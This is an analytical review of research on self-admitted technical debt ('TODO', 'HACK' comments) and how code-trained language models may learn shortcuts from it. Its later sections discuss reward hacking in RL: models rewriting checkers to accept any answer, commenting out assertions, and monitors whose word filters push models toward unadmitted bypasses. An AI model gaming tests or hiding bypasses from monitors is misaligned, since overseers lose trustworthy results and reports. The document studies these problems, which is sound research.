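A language model is trained to predict how developers describe a shortcut as well as the code itself. So it matters how often they present a shortcut as temporary, regretted, forced or acceptable, and how often they keep their promises to fix it.

### What the admissions are about

Cassee and colleagues sorted comments by what the developer wrote, whereas the five standard types of debt sort them by the stage of development a problem belongs to. They read 1,038 different comments from the hand-labelled Java collection and rejected 40 that admitted nothing. The largest group, 429 comments, is about poor implementation choices, such as code that is hard to maintain. Another 229 are about unfinished functions, and 135 are about bugs and incompatibilities. In 89, the developer is waiting for something. The smaller groups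 include 54 comments on documentation and 36 on tests.

Comments about checks are spread across these groups. Among the unfinished functions, 36 comments are about a condition the code should verify before proceeding, and four are about a result it should verify afterwards. For example, a developer on Apache Ant wrote "TODO: delete the file if it is not a valid file". Most of these comments seem to describe checks that nobody had built yet.

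The same collection has examples of all four framings.

| Framing | What the developer conveys | Real comment | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The shortcut will go away | "TODO: temporary initial step towards HHH-1907" | Hibernate |
| Regretted | The shortcut is bad | "Yow...this is still ugly" | JRuby |
| Forced | Something outside the code caused it | "Workaround for JDK bug 4071281" | jEdit |
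| Acceptable | The shortcut will do | "this will generate false positives but we can live with that" | Apache Ant |

Developers often combine framings. One developer wrote "TODO : YUCK!!! fix after HHH-1907 is complete", which frames the shortcut as both temporary and regretted. The calm comment in the table is about the same issue.

Cassee and colleagues did not count how developers frame shortcuts, but some of their smaller categories come close. They found 51 comments about a temporary patch, or about 5% of the sample, and 41 about compatibility or dependencies, where the cause is often someone else's software. Open acceptance is rare, with 11 comments in which the developer tolerates a fault for now and two in which the developer does not intend to improve the code at all. These counts are minimums, because the researchers gave each comment only one category, based on the problem it described.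 Acceptance is probably more common than the comments suggest, because a developer who thinks a shortcut is fine has little reason to comment on it.

### Does an angry comment mean a serious problem?

Cassee and colleagues also judged the tone of 994 of the comments and found 299 (30%) negative. The share was highest for comments about bugs and incompatibilities (49%) and those in which the developer was waiting for something (46%). It was 33% for tests, 29% for poor implementation choices and 13% for unfinished functions.

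The researchers' "negative" category covers more than regret. It includes comments with signs of urgency, repeated exclamation marks or words in capitals, so "the plot field is NOT tested" counts as negative even though the developer may only have wanted to be clear. The researchers agreed only moderately about tone, scoring 0.455 out of 1.

A survey of 46 open-source developers shows that a comment's tone is only loosely related to the importance of the problem. Only 29% agreed that they were more likely to write a negative comment about a more important problem, and 27% said they would read a negative comment as a sign of higher priority. More than half (54%) disagreed that this was an acceptable practice, while 13% agreed. A mild "skip for now" may therefore mark a more dangerous shortcut than an angry FIXME.

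The researchers also described five situations and asked the developers to draft the comment they would write, if any. Only 16 of the 142 drafts (11%) were negative. The researchers caution against comparing this share with the 30% found in real projects, because the five situations cover only a few kinds of debt.

In one of the survey's situations, a check in an email program detected invalid input but did not yet warn the user, and the developer had no time to fix it. Of the 46 developers, 36 drafted a comment, more than for any other situation. Only 23 did when they had to wait for an external API. Developers may admit shortcuts less often at work than in a survey about comments, but the difference between the situations suggests that how often they do so depends on the kind of shortcut.

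Whether developers admit a shortcut may also depend on where they work. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Wilson, 2023) reviews a 2021 study by Fiorella Zampetti, Gianmarco Fucci and others, who interviewed ten developers and then surveyed 52 from industry and 49 from open source. The two groups described similar habits and similar comments. In industry, however, company guidelines may require developers to admit shortcuts, while fear of admitting responsibility discourages them from doing so. Language models learn mostly from public code, so they learn mainly from the comments of people who feel freer to admit a shortcut.

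### Comments that wait for someone else

Some developers name the event that will end the shortcut. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) call this "on-hold" debt in *Wait For It*. The comment states that the developer is waiting for an event or for something to be built elsewhere. In Apache Camel, a developer noted that some copied code could be removed once the makers of the Spring framework had fixed a numbered bug. The researchers found 293 such comments, or about 5%, among 5,529 admissions from 15 projects. One in the database client SQuirreL begins "We know this fails" and gives a bug number.

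The disabled Hadoop test that was waiting for YARN-2261 is also on hold. The checksum comment isn't, because "for now" has no condition.

When a comment says a shortcut is waiting on a numbered issue, researchers can check whether developers followed through. Maipradit, Lin and colleagues, in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, collected 1,530 comments with issue references from ten open-source projects and judged 133 to be on hold. They left out test files, so their results do not cover disabled tests. Developers had already removed 93 of the 133 comments, after a median of 42 days.

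Only 30 of the 93 removals came after the issue was resolved, while 54 came before. In the other nine cases, the issue was still open or its owners had decided not to fix it. About 53% of the on-hold comments were removed on the day the issue closed, and 13% took more than a year to be removed. If these percentages refer to the 30 later removals, they represent 16 and four comments.

Of the 40 comments still in the code, ten were overdue because the issue they cited had already been fixed. Developers removed four of the ten before the researchers could report them. In one of the others, a Hadoop developer had written that a method should be marked as obsolete along with the work in issue HADOOP-1230. That issue was closed, but nobody had made the change. Hadoop's developers agreed that it was still needed and asked for a new issue to discuss it. A shortcut may therefore remain after the event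 its developer named has happened, until somebody notices the comment.

### How many comments disappear, and when?

Potdar and Shihab found that developers removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of admitted debt in the four projects they studied. Later studies found similar variation. Bavota and Russo examined 159 Apache and Eclipse projects and found that developers had removed 57% of admissions, on average after more than 1,000 changes to the project. Admissions still accumulated over time because developers added them faster than they removed them.

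Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, tracked comments that admit technical debt in five open-source Java projects. The median comment lasted between 18 and 172 days, depending on the project, though earlier work had found some more than ten years old. Most removals were by the comment's author.

The dependence on the original author could be a weakness if that person leaves or moves to other work. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026) offers some related evidence. It uses issue reports to trace architectural debt, meaning shortcuts in a system's overall structure. When someone other than the original author fixed the debt, it tended to have lasted longer if many developers had been changing the code. This evidence doesn't come from code comments, though, and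 a commented-out test is much easier to restore than a system's structure.

The median life of 18 to 172 days describes only the comments that somebody removed. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, cleaned the data from the same five projects and counted 3,727 admissions, of which developers had removed 2,243 (60%). The share was 85% in the logging library Log4j but only 31% in Hadoop. Most of Hadoop's admissions were therefore still in the code when the researchers looked, so their final ages were unknown.

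### Does a removed comment mean a repaired shortcut?

Developers can remove a comment without fixing the shortcut it describes. Zampetti and colleagues therefore looked at what else had changed. They discarded cases in which developers had only moved or reworded the comment, which left 1,691 removals.

| What the developer did to the code | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole class (a file-sized unit of code) | 500 | 30% |
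| Deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Left the method unchanged | 176 | 10% |
| Changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Only the last row is likely to contain many repairs, and even there, not every change to a method is a repair. In the Tomcat web server, a developer had written "TODO only set this if it's null", and someone later added that check. Such clear cases are rare. Developers mentioned the debt in the commit message for only about 8% of all removals.

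The 176 unchanged methods matter most for admitted bypasses. If a developer deletes a HACK comment but leaves the check disabled, the bypass remains with no comment admitting it. Other removals have innocent explanations. In the code-review tool Gerrit, a developer had asked in a comment for a better way to sort some items, and the comment was removed with an explanation that the existing order was reasonable. In Tomcat, a developer deleted a TODO as completed, apparently because an earlier change had done the work. Zampetti and colleagues did not count how many of the 176 were of each kind.

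In *Wait For It*, Maipradit and colleagues read the changes for 286 removed admissions from the same five projects. They judged that developers had fixed the debt in 120 cases (42%) and not in the other 166 (58%). This broadly agrees with the table, although the two results aren't independent because they share a data set.

In 24 of the 286 comments, the developer explicitly called the shortcut temporary. Developers fixed 12 of these shortcuts and deleted the other 12 comments without a fix. That 50% repair rate is slightly higher than the 41% for the other comments, but 24 comments are too few to show that calling a shortcut temporary predicts a repair. Eight of the 120 fixes restored commented-out code, which is also how a developer would revive a commented-out assertion.

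If developers removed 60% of the admissions and 42% of those removals were real fixes, the two results together suggest that they had fixed roughly 25% of the admitted shortcuts in these projects by the time of the studies. They removed some of the other shortcuts along with the surrounding code, and may have fixed more later.

### Do developers test the code they have flagged?

A shortcut that stays for years is less dangerous if tests would catch the damage. Yoshimoto and colleagues checked whether tests run the code at these admissions by replacing the comments with print statements in eight Java projects. The projects' tests ran the code at 476 of the 784 admissions the researchers could analyse, or 60.7%.

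| Project | Admissions analysed | Share that tests run | Branch coverage of the whole project | Removals in its history | Removals with a test aimed at the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernate | 528 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 3,125 | 3.9% |
| Storm | 43 | 25.6% | 11.9% | 200 | 0.5% |
| Commons IO | 22 | 95.5% | 85.7% | 22 | 4.5% |
| Maven | 69 | 30.4% | 32.0% | 1,188 | 0.5% |
| Dubbo | 11 | 45.5% | 53.7% | 323 | 8.0% |
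| JFreeChart | 60 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 173 | 0.6% |
| Spoon | 25 | 52.0% | 55.8% | 67 | 19.4% |
| Commons Lang | 26 | 26.9% | 92.9% | 77 | 3.9% |

Hibernate pulls the total up. In the other seven projects together, tests ran the code at only 102 of 256 admissions, or 40%.

Yoshimoto and colleagues compared test coverage of flagged code against a baseline of branch coverage, the share of possible decision outcomes, such as both sides of an `if`, that the tests exercise. They concluded that developers took extra care with flagged code in Hibernate, Storm and Commons IO. In four projects, tests covered the flagged code about as well as the rest or slightly worse. The comparison probably favors the flagged code, because tests can reach a single line more easily than both outcomes of a decision. The type of debt made little difference.

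In Commons Lang, the 18 identical comments are in methods that validate input, on the path the program takes when the input is valid. The project's tests cover only the rejection of bad input, which is enough to reach 92.9% branch coverage but leaves the flagged path untested.

Running a line of code is also a weak way to test it. A test that loads an undamaged file would run the whole checksum function and pass, even if the function verifies nothing. Only a test that supplies a damaged file and expects an error would reveal the missing check.

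Yoshimoto and colleagues then traced the history of the eight projects and found 5,175 removals of admitted debt. In 649 of these (12.5%), the developer added a test in the same change. Two researchers read each of the 649 cases, with a third settling disagreements, and concluded that only 174 (3.4% of all removals) included a test aimed at the debt itself. Most of the other new tests concerned unrelated code.

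One of the projects, Dubbo, has a good example of how to fix a weakened check. A developer admitted that a function for checking whether a service was registered looked at only one registry. A developer later rewrote it to check all of them and added a test. In Hibernate, by contrast, somebody replaced an admittedly "wierd implementation" without adding a test, and the new code introduced a bug.

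The 3.4% probably understates how often developers add an aimed test with a real repair, because the 5,175 removals include deleted classes, which need no new test. If 42% of the removals were real fixes, as in the sample that Maipradit and colleagues read, about 8% of the fixes would have an aimed test, which is still a small share. The researchers also looked only at tests in the same change, so they missed any that a developer added before or after.

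To find out whether the tests helped, the researchers used a language model and each project's history to trace bugs to the changes that introduced them. They then counted removals that led to a later bug in the same method.

| Time since the removal | Bugs after removals with an aimed test (174) | Bugs after other removals (4,874) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3 (1.72%) | 92 (1.89%) |
| Up to 90 days | 4 (2.30%) | 115 (2.36%) |
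| Up to 180 days | 5 (2.87%) | 141 (2.89%) |
| No limit | 11 (6.32%) | 213 (4.37%) |

The two groups are nearly identical for the first six months. Over the whole history, the code with aimed tests had more bugs, but the difference is small in absolute terms. Its 174 removals led to 11 bugs, compared with between seven and eight at the other group's rate. Yoshimoto and colleagues suggest that developers may write tests for the most difficult repairs, that the tests may miss the relevant faults, or that tests may reveal hidden bugs. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations and do not show that testing is useless.

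### What one copy of a repository contains

Training data usually contains each file as it stood on one day, so a shortcut that lasts longer is more likely to be included. Suppose programmers add two shortcuts to a project every day, one that lasts 10 days and one that lasts 1,000. After about three years, the project has 10 of the short-lived kind on any given day, one from each of the last 10 days, and 1,000 of the long-lived kind. The long-lived kind makes up 99% of the total, although programmers wrote equal numbers of both.

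The general rule is that the number of shortcuts present at one time equals the number added per day multiplied by the average number of days they last. If a share *wᵢ* of new shortcuts lasts *tᵢ* days, the share of that kind in the copy is

*wᵢ tᵢ* / Σⱼ *wⱼ tⱼ*.

For the example, this is (0.5 × 1,000) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000), or 0.99.

The removal studies suggest a more realistic version. Suppose developers add 100 admissions a year, remove 60 of them after 100 days and never remove the other 40. The 60% matches the five projects that Zampetti and colleagues studied, and 100 days is within the range of medians that Maldonado and colleagues found. After ten years, the project contains 400 permanent admissions and about 16 that are waiting for removal (60 × 100/365). About 96% of the admissions in the code are then permanent, even though developers remove most of the ones they write.

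Both examples assume that developers add shortcuts at a steady rate. A young or fast-growing project would contain a larger share of recent shortcuts, and deleting old code would remove some of the permanent ones. Abandoning a project has the opposite effect, because even a shortcut meant to last an afternoon stays in the public copy after the last developer leaves.

A developer who writes "for now" may be sincere, and may well restore the check within a week. But the comment then disappears, and later copies of the file contain only the repaired code. The copies that still contain "for now" therefore come disproportionately from projects where nobody went back, which skews the examples of "temporary" shortcuts in the code that models read. The training data includes both the promise and the repair only if it also includes earlier versions of the file.

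A comment such as "HACK: checksum fails on CI, skip for now" reads the same ten years after the edit as it did the next day, and the next line still returns the unverified data. In such files, "temporary" is good evidence of what the developer intended at the time, but poor evidence of how long the shortcut lasted.

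## What could a language model learn from a shortcut with an admission beside it?

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on Python files from GitHub. They argued that such a model writes code as similar as possible to its training data, so they predicted that it would complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even if it could do better. In their tests, Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models. One of their random samples contains an admission that the code is unfinished. When asked for a function that tests whether a number is prime, Codex wrote "TODO: implement this function" followed by `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing.

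Others have since applied the idea to technical debt. OBrien, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?*, asked whether tools trained on code full of admitted debt reproduce its symptoms, and the literature review *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026) reports that models inherit patterns of debt from their training data. When a shortcut has a comment beside it, a model could copy the shortcut, the comment or the connection between them. Reinforcement learning can then make a habit much more or less common than it was in the data.

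### What the frequencies teach

Because a model in pretraining predicts each token from the ones before it, the probability of the programmer's edit to the checksum function splits into two factors:

p(comment, shortcut | earlier code) = p(comment | earlier code) × p(shortcut | earlier code, comment).

The first factor is the probability of an admission at this point in the file, and the second is the probability that the check is missing given that admission.

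Suppose the training data contains 10,000 functions that load a file and ought to verify it. The numbers are invented.

| Functions | Number | Skip the check | Share that skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an admission | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Without an admission | 9,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the 100 functions that have both an admission and a working check, someone may have restored the check and forgotten to delete the comment.

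Suppose a model learns these frequencies exactly. If a user's file already contains the admission, the model skips the check 90% of the time. If the model writes the whole function, it includes the comment as often as the developers did. It then skips the check in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.1% ≈ 10% of functions, the same rate as the developers. The comment marks most of the functions that skip the check, but it doesn't reduce how many do.

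If someone strips the comments before training, the overall rate of skipped checks is still 10%, but the model can no longer tell the two groups apart and predicts 10% everywhere. Its average loss on the choice between keeping and skipping the check is 0.47 bits without the comments and 0.13 bits with them. Since training lowers the loss, it pushes the model to use the comments.

The separation could be useful because if a program stopped the model from writing admissions, the model would follow the pattern of the unmarked functions and skip the check only 1.1% of the time. The rate falls this far in the example because developers admitted 900 of their 1,000 shortcuts. If they had admitted only 100, and 90% of admissions were still accurate, about 9,889 functions would have no comment and 900 of those would skip the check. Blocking admissions would then lower the rate only from 10% to 9.1%.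 It is unknown which case is closer to real code.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues created this kind of separation deliberately. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text and placed a "good" or "bad" tag before it. After training, the researchers started each output with the "good" tag. The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The method also reduced violations of Python's style guide, although filtering out badly scored files reduced them more. The models were small, and the tags were much better labels than developers' comments, because a program applied the same rule to every line, while a line without a comment such as HACK has no label.

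### Three hypotheses

No real model learns the frequencies exactly, so the practical question is how it generalises from them. It might treat the comment as a marker that sets the shortcut apart from normal code. It might learn the comment and the shortcut as a single template, the way people learn a stock phrase. It could also learn the excuse itself, that skipping a check is acceptable if one calls it temporary.

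The best evidence for the marker hypothesis comes from multiple-choice questions. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on questions in which an annotation such as "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the right option. When they moved the annotation to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". Models can therefore learn to depend on a meaningless mark if it consistently accompanies the right answer in training.

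Models depended much more on an annotation when it was reliable during training. In a test with science questions, models trained with an annotation that marked the right answer half the time followed a misleading annotation in 5.3% of cases, while models trained with a perfectly reliable annotation followed it in 94.6%. The dependence carried over to unfamiliar annotations such as "Quality: High". There were signs of it when only about 1% of the training questions had annotations, which matters because admissions are rare in public code. Still, choosing an answer letter is much simpler than writing a function, and a HACK comment is less reliable than these annotations.

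An experiment with code supports the template hypothesis. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small model on insecure code placed under warnings such as "DO NOT USE", and the model then wrote both the warning and the insecure code.

The closest evidence for the excuse hypothesis concerns reasons in general. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, reports that training on the reason for a behaviour can make it generalise better than training on examples alone. If "checksum fails on CI, skip for now" works as a reason, it could lead a model to take the shortcut in situations where the training data contains no shortcuts. Whether it does work as a reason is very uncertain, because the study deliberately trained models on reasons, whereas a developer's excuse is a few words long and often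 explains very little.

The hypotheses predict different results in three experiments.

| Hypothesis | Training comments say "never do this" instead of "skip for now" | The prompt contains an admission in unfamiliar words | The task involves a kind of check that no training example skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Same rate of skipping, because any consistent mark works | The model still skips often, if the words resemble an admission | The model skips the check only after an admission |
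| Template | Same rate, with the new words in the output | The model skips less often than after the familiar words | The model rarely skips the check |
| Excuse | Less skipping | The model skips often if the words make the shortcut sound temporary | The model skips the check and writes a similar excuse |

More than one hypothesis can be true. A model that exactly matched the frequencies in the example would write the admission and the shortcut together in 9% of functions, as the template hypothesis suggests, and would rarely skip the check elsewhere, as the marker hypothesis suggests. The excuse hypothesis, however, predicts shortcuts where the frequencies give no reason to expect them.

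### Does it matter whether the comment comes first?

All of this assumes that the comment comes before the shortcut. A model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so a comment after the shortcut cannot change how likely the shortcut is. If every admission in the example came after the code, the model would skip the check 10% of the time, as if the comments were not there. From the comments, it would learn how likely an admission is after each kind of code, which is 90% after functions that skip the check (900 of 1,000) and 1.1% after functions that keep it (100 of 9,000). Training would then teach the model to recognise a shortcut it had just written, but would not make the shortcut less likely.

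Developers put admissions both before and after the shortcut. In the checksum function, the HACK line is where the call to verify the checksum used to be, so the model reads it just before it would have to write that call. The developer who disabled the Hadoop test also put the explanation first. The JMeter comment "Bug in the above method" comes after the method it describes, too late to mark it.

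A late comment still comes before the rest of the file, so the JMeter comment could make a model expect more bugs in the next method, or just more comments about bugs. The distance between a comment and the code it describes probably matters. Korbak and colleagues found that their tags worked substantially better when placed before each sentence or line instead of once at the start of a document. By the same logic, a HACK comment directly above a missing check should mark the problem better than a general apology at the top of the file.

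The comment's position matters less for models that are also trained to fill gaps. Developers cut a passage out of a file and show the model the text on both sides before it predicts the missing part, so a comment below the gap can influence the code predicted above it. Code editors often use models this way, since programmers tend to work in the middle of a file.

### What changes when tests decide the reward?

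Reinforcement learning on tests rewards code that passes, rather than code that resembles what developers usually write. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives a typical reward, in which the model earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 points if it passes the real tests, or a weaker check that it can exploit. Comments don't affect the reward in either condition.

If nothing else affects the reward, training favors admitted and silent bypasses equally. Suppose a model starts with the rates in the example, so that 9% of its functions contain an admitted bypass and 1% a silent one. If training multiplies both rates by the same factor until 90% of the functions contain a bypass, 81% will contain an admitted one and 9% a silent one. The admissions are then left over from pretraining, and because the reward doesn't depend on them, they could disappear by chance during a long training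 run.

Developers usually reward or penalise other things as well. Suppose a passing solution earns 3 points, and a monitor removes them whenever it detects a bypass. Suppose also that the model can solve 40% of the tasks properly, so an honest attempt earns 1.2 points on average. The detection rates below are invented.

| Monitor | Admitted bypass detected | Silent bypass detected | Average reward, admitted | Average reward, silent | What training favours |
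|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 | Bypasses of either kind |
| Reacts to words such as "skip" and "HACK" | 90% | 50% | 0.3 | 1.5 | Silent bypasses |
| Tends to accept an explanation | 40% | 80% | 1.8 | 0.6 | Admitted bypasses |
| Compares the checks before and after the edit | 95% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.15 | Honest attempts |

A monitor that reacts to words is the most worrying, because it removes the evidence of a shortcut and leaves the shortcut itself. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a penalty from an automatic judge changed the text a model wrote around its hacks.

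Rewarding admissions directly can also go wrong. If a developer adds half a point for an honest comment and leaves the test reward unchanged, an admitted bypass gets 3.5 points and a correct solution with nothing to admit gets 3. Training would then favour the admitted bypass. The excuse hypothesis predicts the same result for a different reason.

### Why a habit makes the first exploit easier to find

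Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model tries it. If a model cheats with probability *q* on each attempt and makes *n* attempts at a task, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, this is 1.6% if *q* is 0.1% and 81% if *q* is 10%. A habit of cheating learned in pretraining raises *q*, so reinforcement learning can reward cheating much sooner.

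Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a direct test of this effect. The researchers asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. They repeated the experiment with six words that the model used at different rates before training.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
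|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rare words took longer to become dominant, but even "Tuesday" was on track to do so. So rarity in the training data delays an exploit but doesn't prevent it.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its attempts were cheating than one that cheated less. The order of the tasks and the learning rate also affected how long this took. Models tended to reach that point sooner with more attempts per task, as the formula suggests.

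*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a model learning a habit from other people's code. The models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reached a target, but they could also edit the file that checked the answer. When trained with a reward for passing, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to cheat. During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating peaked at 80–90% of attempts in two of the previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, while Llama 3.1-8B still hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating stayed near zero.

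The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking function so that it accepted any answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. So a model that has read many functions with disabled checks might try disabling a check first.

A model may learn to cheat without seeing examples. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers first trained four models on invented documents about the testing environment. All four later learned to cheat under a test reward, although their instructions did not mention the exploits. Cheating can also return after attempts to remove it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that it took hold after 164 steps in a new model. Researchers then nearly eliminated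 it with an accurate reward, but it returned in 22 steps when they restored the flawed one. Cheating also persists within a single session, without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents often played several word games before they first cheated, and then almost always cheated again.

None of these experiments used ordinary developers' comments, so the link between HACK comments and reward hacking is an inference. Most admitted bypasses weaken a project's own checks, but an exploit in training has to get past whatever decides the reward. Deleting the checksum call would help a model only if that call made a test fail. A commented-out assertion is a closer match, because a model that can edit the test file could earn its reward by commenting out an assertion too.

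The starting rate is also hard to estimate from counts of comments. By a rough estimate, one file in 570 in The Heap contains an admission of a skipped test, but a model in reinforcement learning often has a failing test and no working solution. The relevant rate is how often developers disabled a test in that situation, which could be many times higher than the rate across all files.

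## What do models write when a TODO comment is in front of them?

To see what a model has learned from these comments, researchers put one in its prompt and read the code it writes. They have tried this with TODO comments, admissions elsewhere in the same file, and commented-out code. The models had already finished training, so the results show how a comment affects the code, but not how the model learned to respond that way.

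### Copilot and 380 TODO comments

OBrien and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, on an early version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then used Codex. They collected 36,381 TODO comments from Python projects with at least 24 stars on GitHub. Removing duplicates and comments in copied libraries left 29,672. They sampled from these until they had 380 that suited the experiment, reading 1,013 in all. They rejected comments that were outside a function, were too vague, or had since disappeared, as well as those whose function had no docstring (a short description at the top of a Python function).

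For each of the 380 functions, they had Copilot write a new body three times inside a copy of the original file, using a different prompt each time. The first prompt contained only the function's header and docstring. The second added the TODO comment at the start of the docstring, and the third added the same comment without the word "TODO". They always took Copilot's first suggestion, which gave 1,140 outputs.

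One example of the procedure is a function that divides two numbers, with the comment "TODO: check divide by zero". Copilot wrote a plain division both from the docstring alone and with the full comment in the prompt. When the comment read only "check divide by zero", Copilot added a test for zero.

In another case, the comment was "TODO: Document", on a function that loads two images. Without the comment, Copilot explained each step in a comment of its own. With it, Copilot wrote much the same code but left out the explanations, reproducing the gap the developer had admitted.

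Human labellers then judged whether each output still had the fault the developer had admitted. Their agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.88 out of 1 over four rounds of training. They did not assess whether the code was correct. They also knew which prompt had produced each output, which could have biased them.

### Recounting the results

The table compares each prompt that contained a comment with the prompt that had none.

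| Comment in the prompt | Outputs without the admitted fault | Fault absent with and without the comment | Lost: fault absent only without the comment | Gained: fault absent only with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 (21.6%) | – | – | – |
| Full TODO comment | 66 (17.4%) | 53 | 29 | 13 |
| Same comment without "TODO" | 99 (26.1%) | 59 | 23 | 40 |

In the second row, Copilot reproduced the fault in 29 of the 82 functions (35.36%) where it had avoided the fault without the comment. OBrien and colleagues misreport this as 35.36% of all 380 comments. The 29 losses are 7.6% of the 380 functions, and subtracting the 13 gains leaves a net loss of 16 functions, or 4.2%.

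Most of the faulty code had little to do with the comment. With the full TODO comment in the prompt, 314 of the generated functions had the fault, but 285 of those also had it without the comment. Many of the comments are about missing features, and Copilot was unlikely to add a feature that the docstring doesn't mention.

McNemar's test can show whether a split of 29 to 13 is likely to be chance. It is designed for two treatments of the same items, and it ignores the 338 functions where the outcome was the same both times. If the comment had no systematic effect, the other 42 should divide about evenly. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

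(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (29 − 13)² / 42 ≈ 6.1.

Chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one of at least 6.1 about 1.4% of the time. So the TODO comment probably made Copilot's code worse, though not by much. The comment without the word "TODO" probably made it better, since 40 gains against 23 losses give a statistic of 4.6.

The published counts do not include a direct comparison of the two prompts that contained a comment, because they omit the overlap between the 66 and the 99. The statistic is smallest if there is no overlap, and even then it is (99 − 66)² / (99 + 66) = 6.6. Deleting one word therefore made a difference that chance would rarely produce.

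The last two columns show that the two kinds of comment differ mainly in how many functions Copilot gained, 13 and 40. It lost about the same number with each, 29 and 23. Some of these losses may be ordinary variation, since Copilot can write different code whenever its prompt changes, and the researchers took only one suggestion per prompt. The word "TODO" seems to have hurt Copilot's results mainly by stopping it from treating the comment as a request.

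### What the word "TODO" conveys

OBrien and colleagues attribute this to Copilot's training data. Developers write a comment such as "TODO: parallel executor" when the executor is missing, so the code below it usually lacks one, while the code below a comment that reads only "parallel executor" usually contains one. Copilot wrote the parallel executor only when the researchers deleted the word "TODO". This fits the marker hypothesis, in which a comment distinguishes one kind of code from another.

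Copilot may also have memorised some of the functions, since both the sample and Codex's training data came from GitHub. A distinctive comment could then have led it to reproduce the developer's original code. The experiment cannot distinguish memorisation of a particular function from a general habit.

Copilot also wrote TODO comments of its own. The prompt for one function contained a comment about a numbered bug, with "TODO" deleted. Copilot's code included an unrelated question, "TODO - Should we copy the alphabet and gap character?" OBrien and colleagues think this reflects similar code in the training data.

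A recent experiment suggests that what a comment says matters much more than its style. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had strong models write comments that explain how to solve a programming problem, then placed those comments at the start of a weaker model's answer. Comments from a correct solution raised the share of problems the weaker models solved by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

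The researchers also introduced a single error into each correct comment, such as the wrong algorithm name, and the gain disappeared. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. Changing the wording, length or tone made no real difference as long as the comments kept the specific information about the task.

The two results are compatible because "TODO" changes a comment's message, not just its tone, by turning a description of what the code does into a description of what it fails to do. An admitted bypass is different because its message doesn't depend on the tag. If someone deletes the tags from the checksum example, the comment still reads "checksum fails on CI, skip for now", which plausibly describes code without the check, so deleting a tag probably wouldn't bring the check back. Pan and colleagues' result also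 suggests that an apology or a "for now" might have little effect on the code, but they tested solution plans, and an excuse may work differently.

### Which comments led to fixes?

OBrien and colleagues looked for what distinguishes useful comments from useless ones. They examined the 122 comments whose fault was absent when the comment was removed or when the word "TODO" was deleted from it. Of these, 80 describe a concrete action, such as "todo: support sparse matrix!!", 40 give some context, 34 mention a possible future change and eight give a reason. Among the other 258 comments, 85 refer to nearby code, as in "todo: clean this up", 39 ask a question and 37 only name a symptom, as in "todo: too much slop permitted".

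Concrete requests plausibly work better, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Copilot had avoided 82 of the 122 faults with no comment in the prompt, so at most 40 of the successes could be due to what the developer wrote. The researchers report the helpful traits only for the successes and the harmful traits only for the failures, so concrete actions might be just as common among the failures.

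If they are right, most comments that admit a skipped check would make poor requests. "Skip for now" refers to code that the model may not be able to see, and "TODO: re-enable" describes a concrete action only if the reader knows what to re-enable. *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2025) found that about 46.7% of TODO comments in open-source projects are of low quality, for example because they are ambiguous or uninformative.

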